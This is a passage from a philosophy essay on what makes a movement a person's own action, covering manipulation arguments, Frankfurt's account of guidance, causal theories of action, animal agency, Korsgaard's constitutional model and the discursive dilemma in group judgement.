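Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with Ernie. Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his free will to do something else, and Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, takes her confidence as a sign that he isn't free to. Mickelson suggests that Ernie's problem may be that he did not create himself, a problem everyone would share, and not that he lives in a deterministic universe. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, rejects the second premise.

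Ernie is the author of his action, at least in the weak sense, because he thinks about what to do, decides and acts intentionally. Diana planned the whole thing, but that doesn't show that the action is really hers. She may well share the blame, and perhaps deserves all of it, but being to blame for an action is different from being its author. Ernie is a much harder case for the original argument than the thermostat, because his maker chose his goals and, in effect, every step he would take towards them.

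Derk Pereboom's four cases make the manipulation more gradual. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes them, each ends with a person committing murder:

1. Manipulators stimulate her brain and produce her decisions from moment to moment.
2. Manipulators program her in advance with the psychology that will later lead her to kill, and she then lives a seemingly normal life.
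3. Her community indoctrinates her strictly throughout her childhood and youth.
4. She grows up normally in a deterministic universe.

In every case she meets the conditions that various compatibilists consider sufficient for responsibility. Pereboom thinks she is clearly not responsible in the first case. He finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that she isn't responsible in the fourth either.

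The difference between direct stimulation and programming in advance does seem to matter for authorship. If manipulators programmed the woman years ago and the intended victim has since moved house, she will have to find the new address herself. If they instead produce each of her decisions at the time, they have to respond to the news, and she will stop if they change their minds. Their control then resembles that of the child who pushes the thermostat's contacts together with a pencil, except that it works through her thoughts. One can therefore doubt that she is the author under direct stimulation without doubting it in the other three cases, whatever one thinks about responsibility.

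### Whether history matters

In another of Mele's examples, Ann and Beth have nearly identical psychologies when they act. Ann developed her values in the usual way. Somebody implanted the same values in Beth, by a method that bypassed her ability to assess them, and she cannot get rid of them. Mele thinks that compatibilists should say that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Only their histories differ, so autonomy would depend on how a person acquired her values, just as whether a burn is a sunburn depends on what caused it.

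Mele's condition is negative. It excludes certain histories but doesn't require any particular one. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) agrees that history matters but favours a positive condition. An advantage of the negative version is that it doesn't require young children, who can't yet assess any values, to have chosen their first ones. Surprisingly, Ernie also meets the negative condition, because he didn't exist when Diana did her work and so she never bypassed his ability to assess his values. Mele accepts that a compatibilist will have to call Ernie free.

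Frankfurt rejects any condition about how a person acquired her motives. He thinks what matters is the structure of those motives when she acts, including whether she endorses the desires that move her. In a 2002 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, she is responsible for the choices it leads her to make. Circumstances that we don't control shape all of us, and he thinks it is irrelevant whether they are natural forces or another person's plan.

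Frankfurt's position is more plausible on the weak reading of authorship. If Beth spends the day after the manipulation writing, she is the one who writes. Mele's view has more appeal on the middle reading, which asks whether her conduct expresses where she stands, because that day's work seems to reflect the manipulators' values more than hers. Bratman's theory offers one explanation. He thinks a person's plans and policies connect her present conduct to her past, and the manipulation breaks that connection.

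But Beth also differs from most people in that she can't give up her new values. Dennett has suggested that some fact about Beth as she is now, rather than her past, may explain why she isn't responsible, and her inability to give up these values is a natural candidate. Suppose the manipulators had instead given her values that she could examine and abandon, and that over ten years she had defended them against her friends, changed some and kept the rest. Most people would then count them as hers, although they came from the same source. The thermostat may also have had the same setting for ten years, but it had no way to question or change it.

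## Attribution: the whole system moves, not a part of it

A movement can serve a person's own goal without being something she does. When the light fades, a woman's pupils widen. This helps her see, which is a goal nobody had to give her, yet it would be odd to say that she widened them. Frankfurt uses the example of the pupil in his 1978 paper *The Problem of Action*, where he argues against the causal theory of action. He agrees that actions have causes, as other events do, but denies that an event is an action because of how it came about. He thinks it depends on whether the movement is under the person's guidance while it is happening.

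### The spider and the coasting driver

Suppose a spider walks across a table. Later a child ties strings to its legs and pulls them so that they make exactly the same movements. The spider moves its legs in the first case but not in the second. Frankfurt thinks this is the same contrast as the one between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm somebody else lifts. *Mind and Reality*, a course of philosophy lectures, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

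1. There is a contrast between what a spider does and what merely happens to it.
2. The contrast between what a person does and what merely happens to her is the same.
3. Spiders have no intentions.
4. So intentions can't explain the contrast, either in spiders or in people.

The lectures treat the second premise as the most promising to attack. A causal theorist could say that intentions do for people what some simpler state does for spiders, much as lungs and gills both supply oxygen. But Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, points out that people also do things they don't intend, such as scratching an itch absent-mindedly or fiddling with a necklace. These movements are the person's own in much the same way that a spider's movements are the spider's own, which makes the second premise more plausible.

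The third premise is less secure than it looks. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Steward describes a jumping spider, *Portia*, that two biologists watched in an Australian rainforest. After failing to lure another spider out of the middle of its web, it disappeared for about an hour, then came out on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat its prey. That looks a lot like carrying out a plan. But Frankfurt needs only one animal that acts without intentions, and there are much simpler animals than *Portia*.

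Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if it adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and if whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustment. When a passing cloud dims the light, a person's pupils widen to compensate. The cloud explains the dimness, but a further mechanism is needed to explain the widening, so the widening is purposive. It still isn't an action, because that mechanism, rather than the person, guides it.

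Guidance doesn't require correction. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be satisfied with its speed and direction and do nothing. Frankfurt says the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. If he fell asleep, he would no longer be prepared to intervene, and if his brakes and steering had failed without his knowledge, he would be prepared but unable. The car might follow the same path in all three cases, but he guides it only in the first.

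Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, calls this a passive form of control. He says Frankfurt needs the control to be passive because, if controlling a movement were itself an action, Frankfurt would be defining action in terms of another action.

Passive control may be too easy to have, though. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal and a hand near the wheel is also prepared to intervene, yet the learner is the one driving. Di Nucci considers a similar case, in which an invisible superhero stands ready to correct a gunman's shot but never needs to. He suggests that the gunman and the superhero may both have guided the bullet and killed the victim. We can reasonably blame the superhero for letting the victim die, but that doesn't make the shooting his. Black, who stands by in case Jones decides the wrong way, is in much the same position, and Frankfurt's use of that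 example depends on Jones having acted by himself.

### Whose guidance is it?

Something else can also guide a person's movements. *Mind and Reality* gives the example of someone strapped to an exercise bike whose wheels turn by themselves, so that the bike guides her legs. It is easy to exclude this movement from her actions because the bike is not part of her. The widening of her pupil is harder to exclude, since the mechanism that causes it is inside her and works for her benefit.

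Frankfurt says that we don't normally guide the mechanisms that steer our movements. When we act, their activity is our guidance of what we do. This view avoids a regress. If a mechanism's guidance belonged to a person only when she guided the mechanism, she would need a second mechanism to guide the first, and so on. Frankfurt's view seems right, but it doesn't explain why the activity of one mechanism is a person's guidance of her arm while the activity of another is not her guidance of her pupils. As *Mind and Reality* notes, his view still needs an account of when guidance is attributable to an agent.

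The thermostat fits Frankfurt's description of purposive behaviour well. When the room is at 68 degrees and cooling, the thermostat resembles the coasting driver because its switch stays open but will close at 66. If the sensor has stuck at 72, the room might stay warm on a mild day, but the thermostat is no longer guiding the temperature.

A child who pushes the thermostat's contacts together with a pencil is the counterpart to the spider on strings, but the thermostat has no counterpart to the pupil case. We can say that a mechanism in the woman, and not the woman herself, widened her pupils, because there is much more to her than that mechanism. The thermostat contains only the loop. The guidance may belong to the thermostat, since there is no other part it could belong to, but then "the thermostat turned on the heater" means no more than "the loop turned on the heater".

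Suppose a central controller runs a building's boiler, blinds and ventilation, balancing the cost of fuel against the comfort of the people inside. The boiler also has a frost valve that starts it when the temperature falls to 40 degrees, whatever the controller is doing. If the boiler starts on a freezing night, we can sensibly ask whether the whole system started it or only the valve did. An ordinary thermostat is too simple for that question to arise.

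### The nervous climber

Causal theorists have their own reason to be interested in control, because their theory requires an agent's beliefs, desires or intentions to cause the movement "in the right way". An example from Davidson (1973) shows why they need that qualification. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His belief and desire would have been a reason for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally.

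In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Here what happened differs from what the gunman had in mind. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of causes must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning, in this case from the trigger to the bullet to the wound. Davidson was unsure whether this would work even for the pigs, and he thought the climber's case was insurmountable. The trouble there arises before the body moves, and the climber has no plan for events to depart from at that stage, because people don't usually plan how their intentions will move their fingers.

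One might also require that the belief and desire first make the climber want to loosen his hold, and that this want then cause the loosening. But Davidson replies that we would have to ask how they produced the want, and how the want loosened his fingers. His nerves could have intervened at either point. We cannot just exclude nervousness, because a man can be shaking with nerves and still let go on purpose. Any list of causal routes to exclude would miss some that nobody had thought of.

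Davidson concluded that we can't define intentional action by listing its causes. If we could, we would have a law that people always act intentionally in certain conditions, and we would no longer need to mention causes. He called the unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance". He still believed that reasons cause actions, and the climber example doesn't refute that. It shows only that being caused by the right reasons isn't enough to make an action intentional.

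### Control that lasts as long as the movement

Frankfurt says that a person who is acting is in touch with her movements in a way that she isn't when they merely happen. He objects that a theory that mentions only earlier causes allows her to lose that connection as soon as the movement begins. *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, another set of lecture notes, answers that an intention can continue to have an effect after the movement begins. Someone swimming the English Channel keeps swimming because she intends to reach the other side, and if she gives up that intention, she can climb into the boat.

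This suggests adding a requirement that the intention guide and sustain the movement, not merely start it. In the version Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed in 1994, the agent must follow a plan that is part of the intention. The requirement handles the case of Davidson's climber, because once he has lost his nerve, his intention (if he formed one) has no further role, and his hands would open even if he changed his mind.

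Suppose instead that his hands shake only as long as he means to let go, so that he would recover his grip if he changed his mind. His intention now sustains the loosening throughout, but the loosening is still an accident. He lacks the capacity for correction that Frankfurt described. If the rope caught on his glove, a climber who was letting go on purpose would shake it free, but this one would only keep trembling. So it is not enough for an intention to sustain a movement, because the agent must also be able to adjust it.

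Di Nucci attacks the part of the proposal that concerns plans. The gunman may have had no plan more detailed than to shoot his victim dead. If we give him one, such as hitting the victim in the chest, we can invent an accident that fits that plan too: the bullet strikes a bulletproof vest and knocks the victim onto a knife. Even a plan that succeeds in every detail doesn't guarantee control. Suppose Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet goes exactly where he intended and kills her, but only because an invisible superhero grabbed it halfway and steered it. Di Nucci says Ian did not kill her.

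Di Nucci concludes that control is necessary for action and that the causal theory is therefore false. The second conclusion is premature, because he allows that guidance may consist of causal mechanisms. A causal theorist can therefore include control in the theory as a causal relation that lasts as long as the movement does. She would give up the idea that earlier causes are enough for action but could still hold that actions depend on causes of a certain kind.

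Very quick movements, such as flicking a light switch, are still a problem because they may leave no time for correction. We could say that the person controlled the whole movement of reaching for the switch, or that she set the force and direction of the flick in advance, but the second answer again relies on earlier causes. The repair also has to require that the control be the agent's own, because the superhero has excellent control over the bullet. It therefore needs an account of attribution just as much as Frankfurt does.

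### Burge on primitive agency

Tyler Burge offers an account that covers very simple animals. In a 2009 paper, "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms", and a 2010 book, he argues that an organism can act without representing anything, that is, without any internal state that stands for how things are or how it wants them to be. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, quotes the book's central idea that action is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism", which comes from the individual's central behavioural capacities and not purely from its subsystems.

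Burge's examples of action include eating, swimming, navigating and mating. A paramecium, a single-celled animal, eats by turning its whole body so that the opening to its gullet faces the food. This turning is the paramecium's action. The widening of the gullet is not, because it belongs only to a subsystem, and neither is the transfer of proteins through the cell's membranes, because it does not involve the behaviour of the whole animal.

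Some behaviour belongs to the whole animal but is passive. Burge's examples are shivering, coughing, sneezing and a deer freezing in a car's headlights. These behaviours are useful, but they don't normally come from the animal's central capacities. This correctly rules out the kitten's shivering as an action, though it seemed to meet all three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed for minimal agency.

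Pollon objects that nothing in biology corresponds to these central capacities. For larger animals, Burge links them roughly to the central nervous system. But that system also controls the behaviour he calls passive. The hypothalamus triggers shivering, the brain stem controls coughing, and sneezing depends mainly on the medulla. We could restrict the central capacities to the brain's two hemispheres, but Pollon points out that the hemispheres work largely through representations, which Burge wanted to do without.

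In a single cell, control is spread throughout the cell and has no centre. The nucleus regulates almost everything the cell does, including what Burge would not call action, but it doesn't directly steer the cell. In algae that swim towards light, for example, sensors in the cell's membrane let in charged particles, which change the beat of the hairs that propel the cell.

Burge says that his formula is not a definition, that examples drive his account, and that anatomy only sometimes shows what is central. Pollon answers that an account this flexible is compatible with any theory of action and that no discovery about animals could refute it. This objection is somewhat harsh, because the formula does explain why turning towards food differs from the widening of a gullet. But the formula gives little help with cases not already on Burge's list.

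### Steward's settlers

Steward thinks an agent has a body and doesn't just consist of one. On her view, a movement is the animal's own because the animal settles whether, when or how it happens. A cow can't decide to give up grazing, but as it wanders across a field it makes movements that didn't have to happen exactly when or how they did, even given everything that had happened before.

Steward explains this with a medieval distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve, because in water under the right conditions it can do nothing else. A person has a two-way power to raise her arm, since she can also refrain. Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers within the limits set by instinct. A dog can urinate now or chase the stick first, and even a spider may be able to choose between two places for its web.

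Steward's view is more demanding than Burge's because it rules out determinism. If the past and the laws of nature fixed every movement of the cow, nothing would be left for the cow to settle. Randomness wouldn't help either, since a chance movement is no more up to the cow than an inevitable one. Steward acknowledges that she needs a metaphysical account of how an animal could settle something that is neither determined nor a matter of chance.

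But if physicists proved tomorrow that the universe is deterministic, there would still be a difference between a spider walking across a table and one whose legs a child is pulling with strings. Steward could say that neither movement was up to the spider, but she wants her theory to explain Frankfurt's contrast, and determinism wouldn't remove it. Two-way powers may matter for free will, but they don't seem necessary for weak authorship.

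### Reflexes, heartbeats, bacteria and a vacuum cleaner

When a doctor taps a patient's knee and her leg kicks, Burge's and Steward's theories both imply that the patient did not kick. Burge holds that such a simple reflex is not even passive behaviour, because it belongs only to a subsystem. Steward holds that the tap leaves the patient nothing to settle. But the knee jerk is a stretch reflex, and Pollon argues that stretch reflexes could count as behaviour of the whole animal even on Burge's view. They coordinate opposing muscles and help to correct posture, and we normally say that the animal corrected its posture.

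A heartbeat also belongs to a subsystem, and we can't choose to skip one. A woman can make her heart beat faster by running upstairs, but she settles only whether to run. Her heart responds to exercise, fear and sleep, so it is closely coordinated with the rest of her body, yet its beating isn't something she does. We therefore shouldn't read "coordinated" too loosely in Burge's formula.

The theories disagree about the bacterium that swims towards sugar. Burge's treatment of the paramecium seems to apply to it too, since the whole cell travels and the swimming helps it to feed. Steward doubts that even a paramecium is an agent. The direction in which a paramecium swims depends on a fairly small number of factors, such as the temperature and acidity of the water, and if these turned out to determine its movements, she would class it with robots and self-driving cars.

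Fulda, a philosopher of biology, argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. In his view, being able to respond to the opportunities their surroundings offer is enough to make them agents. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* goes further and treats a bacterium's movement through chemicals as a process of weighing several goals. If that is right, a bacterium has more to coordinate than a thermostat does, but weighing goals by a fixed rule would not give it a two-way power.

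The last example is a robot vacuum cleaner that drives forward until it bumps into a chair, then backs away and turns by a random angle. When its battery runs low, it stops cleaning and looks for its charging dock. One processor coordinates its wheels, brushes and sensors, so it arguably has a clearer centre than the bacterium. Burge's account is about organisms, and he understands their functions in terms of survival and reproduction, which would exclude the vacuum cleaner. But that reason concerns whose purposes the cleaning serves, and the machine's parts are still coordinated. Steward would exclude it because its program and the furniture settle where it goes. The random turns make its path unpredictable, but they don't make it any more up to the machine.

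Unlike the thermostat, the vacuum cleaner at least allows this distinction. If a faulty motor makes one wheel spin while the processor is signalling it to stop, we can say that the wheel turned but the machine as a whole did not turn it.

### Whether the whole is anything more than its parts

All of this assumes that an animal can do something as a whole. A sceptic may reply that the spider's nerves and muscles move its legs, that chemical reactions drive the nerves and muscles, and that this leaves nothing for the spider to do. The same worry applies to people. *Agency and Alienation* quotes David Velleman, who describes the problem as one of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

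Steward rejects the sceptic's picture, which in her view turns us into mere arenas for chemical and electrical reactions. She argues in The Philosophers' Magazine that the alternative is easier to accept if two-way powers are common among animals, because then we aren't claiming a special exemption for humans. Evolution could have produced such powers in creatures with complex and competing goals. These points make the powers seem less suspicious but don't explain how an animal can have them if its cells have only one-way powers.

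In *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, McAdam (2007) gives a reply that doesn't depend on indeterminism. When a quarterback throws a pass and a receiver catches it and runs into the end zone, the players do all the throwing and running, but the team scores the touchdown, because the rules give the players roles through which the team can act. McAdam thinks that an animal's nature similarly gives its parts roles. A part moves the whole animal if its function is to produce behaviour in pursuit of the animal's own ends. In human beings he assigns this role to desire, which tracks what is good for the person and moves her towards it.

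This explains how a part's activity can also be the activity of the whole, but it may count too many movements as the system's own actions. Shivering serves the kitten's ends too, and McAdam can exclude it only by requiring that the movement come from desire. But he also applies the general account to robots, which have no desires in the ordinary sense. If a robot's parts can have the right functions because an engineer designed them, it is hard to see why a thermostat's parts can't.

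A simpler answer to the sceptic is that the woman is not something separate from her nerves and muscles, competing with them to raise her arm, so their raising it doesn't prevent her from raising it. Frankfurt's contrast also remains when we explain movement in terms of parts, because signals from the spider's own nervous system move its legs when it walks but not when the child pulls the strings.

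But the muscles that widen the woman's pupils are parts of her too, so we still need a reason to treat them differently. A plausible reason is that her arm's movement is connected with the rest of her. If she has raised her hand to ask a question and somebody else asks it first, she will lower it. She can keep it up despite an ache, or use the other hand if she is holding a cup. She can't keep her pupils narrow just by deciding to. On this view, attribution depends on how much of the rest of the system can influence a movement, which is a matter of degree. Christine Korsgaard sets a stricter standard for people, attributing an action to a person only if it comes from her constitution as a whole.

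## Integration: parts that act as one

Suppose a woman writing a letter late at night wants to finish it but also wants to sleep, and eventually goes to bed. Both desires are hers, and she could have stayed up. But if the desire for sleep was simply stronger, was going to bed her action or only an effect of that desire? Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, holds that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole, and not from "some force working on or in the person". She therefore has to explain how desires, habits and judgements form a whole that can act. Her answer is integration, which means organising a system's parts, motives or judgements so that the result is the output of the whole.

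### Two pictures of the mind

Korsgaard contrasts two pictures of how motives produce action. She calls the first the Combat Model and finds it in David Hume's description of philosophers who talk of a combat between reason and passion. On this model, reason and passion are two forces in the soul, and a person does whatever the stronger one makes her do. Korsgaard asks how actions would then differ from blushes or muscle spasms, which also result from forces inside a person.

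If we add a person who chooses which force to follow, it is hard to say who she is apart from her reason and her passion. If she compares their merits, she has already sided with reason, because comparing merits is reasoning, and we can't explain how she could ever choose passion. If she has sided with neither, she has no basis for a choice.

The alternative is the Constitutional Model, which comes from Plato's *Republic*. Plato compares the soul to a city with three classes: rulers, soldiers who carry out the rulers' orders, and the farmers, craftsmen and merchants who supply what the city needs. The corresponding parts of the soul are reason, spirit (the part that shows itself in anger and indignation) and appetite. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision. When a woman is thirsty, her appetite proposes a drink, and her reason may refuse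 because the water is dirty. If the water is clean, reason agrees and she drinks, so the parts have different jobs even when they don't disagree. Spirit is needed because pain, pleasure or fear can distract people from what they have decided to do.

On this model, an action belongs to the whole because of the procedure that produced it. A Spartan's attack on an Athenian is an act of war by Sparta only if he is a soldier acting on the orders of Sparta's rulers. Likewise, going to bed is the letter writer's action if her reason accepted the proposal to sleep. For Korsgaard, the woman identifies with her constitution, under which reason decides, rather than with her reason as the winning side.

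A city's decision can be foolish and still count as the city's own. When a jury acquits a defendant, the acquittal stands even if new evidence shows that he was guilty. Korsgaard thinks people accept such results because they could not act together without some procedure for deciding. But a general who starts a war without authority has not made a decision for the city, even if the war is sensible.

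### From attribution to principles

Korsgaard uses the Constitutional Model to argue that anyone who acts must act on principles. In outline, the argument is:

1. A movement is an action only if we can attribute it to the person as a whole.
2. We can attribute it to her as a whole only if she is something over and above her incentives, the features of things that attract or repel her.
3. She is something over and above her incentives only if she chooses between them on a principle that she regards as expressing herself.
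4. A principle that applied only to the present occasion would not distinguish her from the incentive of the moment.
5. So a person acts only if she chooses on a principle that also applies to other cases.

To support the third premise, Korsgaard imagines someone who wants to do two incompatible things and has a principle that favours one of them. If she saw the principle as merely a third force that happened to add to the strength of one desire, she would be watching the conflict rather than causing her action.

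The fourth premise concerns what Korsgaard calls particularistic willing, which is acting on a reason that has no implications for any other occasion. Someone who willed this way couldn't even have the policy of doing whatever she felt like, because that policy covers many occasions. She would identify completely with one urge, then with the next, and nothing would count as her except a series of unrelated impulses.

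The conclusion is less demanding than it sounds, because a principle can be very specific and people can revise it. Wanting to be a doctor seems a good reason to become one, but if everyone acted on it, nobody would be left to grow food. Korsgaard says this reveals an unstated condition, that society needs more doctors. She calls such a principle provisionally universal, because anyone who holds it is committed to revising it when they meet an exception. We treat rough causal laws the same way. If a struck match doesn't light, we look for an explanation, such as a gust of wind.

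Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is the requirement to act only on principles that one can will as universal laws. If Korsgaard is right, everyone who acts is already trying to follow it. She acknowledges that it takes a further argument to get from this formal requirement to ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against stealing.

In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, Garnett doubts that an agent needs a general principle. He borrows a case from Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has better reasons to give up her child for adoption than to keep it. She can't bring herself to sign the papers, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She can do this without wanting other mothers to do the same, or wanting to do the same herself with a future child. Garnett compares her to a child who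 wants his own blanket and would not accept another exactly like it. The child has no general principle about blankets, though he knows that his is one among many.

Garnett also argues that principles have no advantage over desires in this respect. A person can step back from a principle and come to see it as just another force in her, as she can with a desire.

The mother is a convincing counterexample, because keeping the child is surely her own action. It isn't a passing impulse, since she will presumably refuse to sign next week as well, and rearrange her work and her home to look after the child. This suggests that Korsgaard is right that an action must come from the whole person, but wrong that this requires a general principle.

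The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* uses an example to make Korsgaard's demand for principles more intuitive. A colony of tiny creatures from outer space is impersonating a man called Melvin. If one creature whispers "left" and its neighbours follow, and then another whispers "right", Melvin will sway back and forth and his wife will realise that something is wrong. To pass as one person, the creatures need a general rule for coordinating their movements. But Melvin doesn't need to know the rule. Something must also coordinate a spider's eight legs, and the spider probably hasn't chosen a principle for this.

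### Instinct as an animal's principle

Korsgaard wants to count animals as agents, though Kant's theory seems to leave no room for animal action because animals don't deliberate about principles. *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, by Kohler, explains her account. Every action involves an incentive and a principle, and an animal's principles are its instincts. When a hawk sees a mouse, the sight is the incentive, and instinct connects it to the movements of the chase. If the sight alone caused the movements, the hawk would be controlled by its perceptions. The hawk contributes the instinct itself, because the instinct is part of how the hawk is organised. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, quotes Korsgaard's summary: "Her instincts are her principles, and they constitute her will".

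An animal can learn and can choose between two hiding places, but it cannot question whether danger is a reason to hide. In *Body as unity of action*, Thompson uses a giraffe to illustrate what this account counts as action. A giraffe that stretches up to eat leaves is acting, because reaching with a long neck is part of the form of giraffes. If it accidentally falls off a cliff, the fall is not an action, not even a defective one.

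For Korsgaard, the spider that builds a web therefore counts as an author, but the bacterium probably doesn't, because she requires a representation of the world to guide the movement. Kohler says that plants and artefacts fail this requirement even though their parts have functions, and suggests extending agency to simpler organisms, as Tyler Burge does. But the requirement has little to do with integration, since a system's parts can work together even if none of them represents anything.

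Conflict between instincts is a greater difficulty. Suppose a hungry giraffe is eating when it sees a lion and runs. Presumably its impulse to flee was stronger than its impulse to eat. If running away is still the giraffe's own action, then an action can have an author even when the strongest motive alone determines it, as on the Combat Model. Korsgaard could reply that the giraffe's nature gives flight priority over food, so its running comes from how the whole animal is organised. But a person's nature might also give priority to whichever desire is stronger. Korsgaard treats people differently because they can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. If so, the need for principles comes from this self-consciousness and not from action as such.

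### The problem of bad action

If only a unified person can act, and only good principles unify a person, then a wrongdoer never acts. A thief could say that the theft wasn't his action because his greed caused it. Korsgaard finds this problem in both of her main sources. Plato's Socrates says that completely unjust people can't accomplish anything, and Kant sometimes seems to say that bad behaviour is just the effect of desires at work in us. Either view would make it hard to hold anybody responsible for bad behaviour.

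Korsgaard answers that a bad action is a defective action, just as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. A house is a shelter, so anyone who builds one has to aim at keeping out the rain. A careless builder does the same thing as a good one, but badly, and he ends up with no house at all only if he does it extremely badly. She thinks people who act badly are likewise trying to constitute themselves as unified agents, but doing it badly.

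She gives several examples of people who govern themselves badly. Harriet, based on a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*, is a free citizen with a normal mind, but she governs herself only by letting Emma govern her, asking her what to do in every important decision. Other examples come from Plato, who describes people who live by honour, by prudence about money, by whatever desire comes along, or by a single obsession. Someone who lives by honour stays unified most of the time, but he may be unable to surrender when surrender would be best for his city.

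In Korsgaard's example, a student named Jeremy acts on whatever desire comes along. He sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop, but before he can look at it he meets a friend, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, and his head hurts too much to study. Korsgaard says it is only an accident that each of Jeremy's desires defeats the one before, but it would be equally accidental if his desires didn't defeat each other on another evening.

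Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, finds this a strange picture of wrongdoing, since people often pursue evil ends with careful plans and may be very well unified. She also sees a conflict within Korsgaard's theory. Korsgaard argues for morality by claiming that anyone who governs herself is thereby committed to the categorical imperative, but she explains bad action by claiming that people can govern themselves by some other law, such as honour or money. If they can, governing oneself doesn't commit one to the categorical imperative.

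Pauer-Studer's solution is to distinguish constitutive rules, which make a practice what it is, from regulative rules, which guide its participants. The rules of chess are both. If a player moves a pawn sideways once, his opponent will correct him and the game will go on, but if he keeps doing it, his opponent will conclude that he has stopped playing chess. Pauer-Studer holds that the categorical imperative is constitutive of morality but not of agency. Someone who lies breaks one of morality's regulative rules. A person who rejects morality altogether may no longer be a moral agent, but he is still an agent, just as someone who gives up chess can still do other things.

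The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a test case, an ideal Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He reflects on his impulses and resists those that conflict with the code, so he seems to govern himself as well as anyone does. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso's obligations under the code are real, but thought that if he reflected far enough, he would come to value his own humanity and give up the code. Pauer-Studer replied that the authority of morality can't depend on how much a Mafioso reflects.

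Pauer-Studer's solution creates no obvious problem for an account of authorship, since we can still require an agent to be organised while denying that only moral principles can organise her. It is a problem for Korsgaard's larger project, because we can no longer show that people are committed to morality simply because they act. Pauer-Studer accepts this and argues for morality on other grounds, chiefly that we all have reason to want relations of mutual respect.

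### What kind of unity?

Garnett mainly objects that Korsgaard uses "unity" in more than one sense. Her reply about defective actions works only if unity comes in degrees, as the quality of a house does. But her argument against particularistic willing distinguishes only between people who choose on a principle and people who don't. Jeremy does have a principle, to act on his strongest desire, and he follows it all evening. Korsgaard criticizes the quality of his constitution, but she has not shown that an agent needs a good one.

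Garnett supports this with two deliberately bad arguments. The first is that a house needs some kind of unity, so the architect Frank Gehry's house in Santa Monica is defective because he designed its parts to clash. That conclusion doesn't follow. The second is that republican constitutions are defective because they divide power between institutions that can obstruct one another, but this division doesn't make them defective.

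He also doubts that Jeremy's wasted evening shows anything about his character. If the book were a rare edition that Jeremy had long wanted to give his father, and the friend were someone whose affection he hoped to win, he would have good reasons for each change of plan, but the evening would end the same way. By contrast, a person with a single obsession, whom Plato considers the worst governed of all, would be much less likely to waste an evening like this.

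Chappell offers Korsgaard some support from history, observing that effective villains are more common in fiction than in life. Hitler got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept in the afternoon, while Himmler spent much of his time designing uniforms and medals. Chappell concedes that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. But even if most wicked people are disorganised, a lazy dictator's orders are still his own actions. And Susan Wolf's contented torturer JoJo seems to have less inner conflict than many decent people.

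One of Plato's own arguments supports the same conclusion. Socrates says that a band of thieves could not achieve its goal if its members were unjust to one another. This is plausible, because thieves who steal from each other will soon stop working together. But they need to be fair only among themselves. If they share the loot by an agreed rule and each does his own job, they can rob a temple efficiently. Acting as a group seems to require some internal order, however the group treats other people.

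### A committee that contradicts itself

A committee has no mind of its own in which reason could assess appetite, so its members have to integrate their judgements in some other way. Voting is a less reliable way to do this than one might expect. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) illustrate the problem with a court of three judges, but they say it can affect any group that has to settle several connected questions, including promotion committees.

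Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to decide whether to promote an employee. They agree that she should get the promotion if and only if she is well qualified and has enough experience. They vote as follows:

| | Is she well qualified? | Does she have enough experience? | Should she get the promotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

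Each member is consistent. But if the committee decides every question by majority, it holds that the employee meets both requirements for promotion and that she should not be promoted. If she asks why, the committee can't give her a reason it accepts, because a majority has rejected both Ana's view that she lacks experience and Ben's view that she lacks qualifications.

List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgements consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. Under a premise-based rule, for example, the members vote only on qualifications and experience, and the results determine the decision. The committee then promotes the employee, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Alternatively, it can vote only on the promotion and refuse it, but then it has no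 collective view about why. It could also keep the refusal and reverse its judgement on one of the requirements.

In another of their examples, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different claim, so each claim has a two-to-one majority. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but a premise-based rule commits them to it.

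A cleverer way of counting votes would not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition alike. The promotion committee shows why. Consider these propositions:

- The employee is well qualified.
- She has enough experience.
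- She does not have both.

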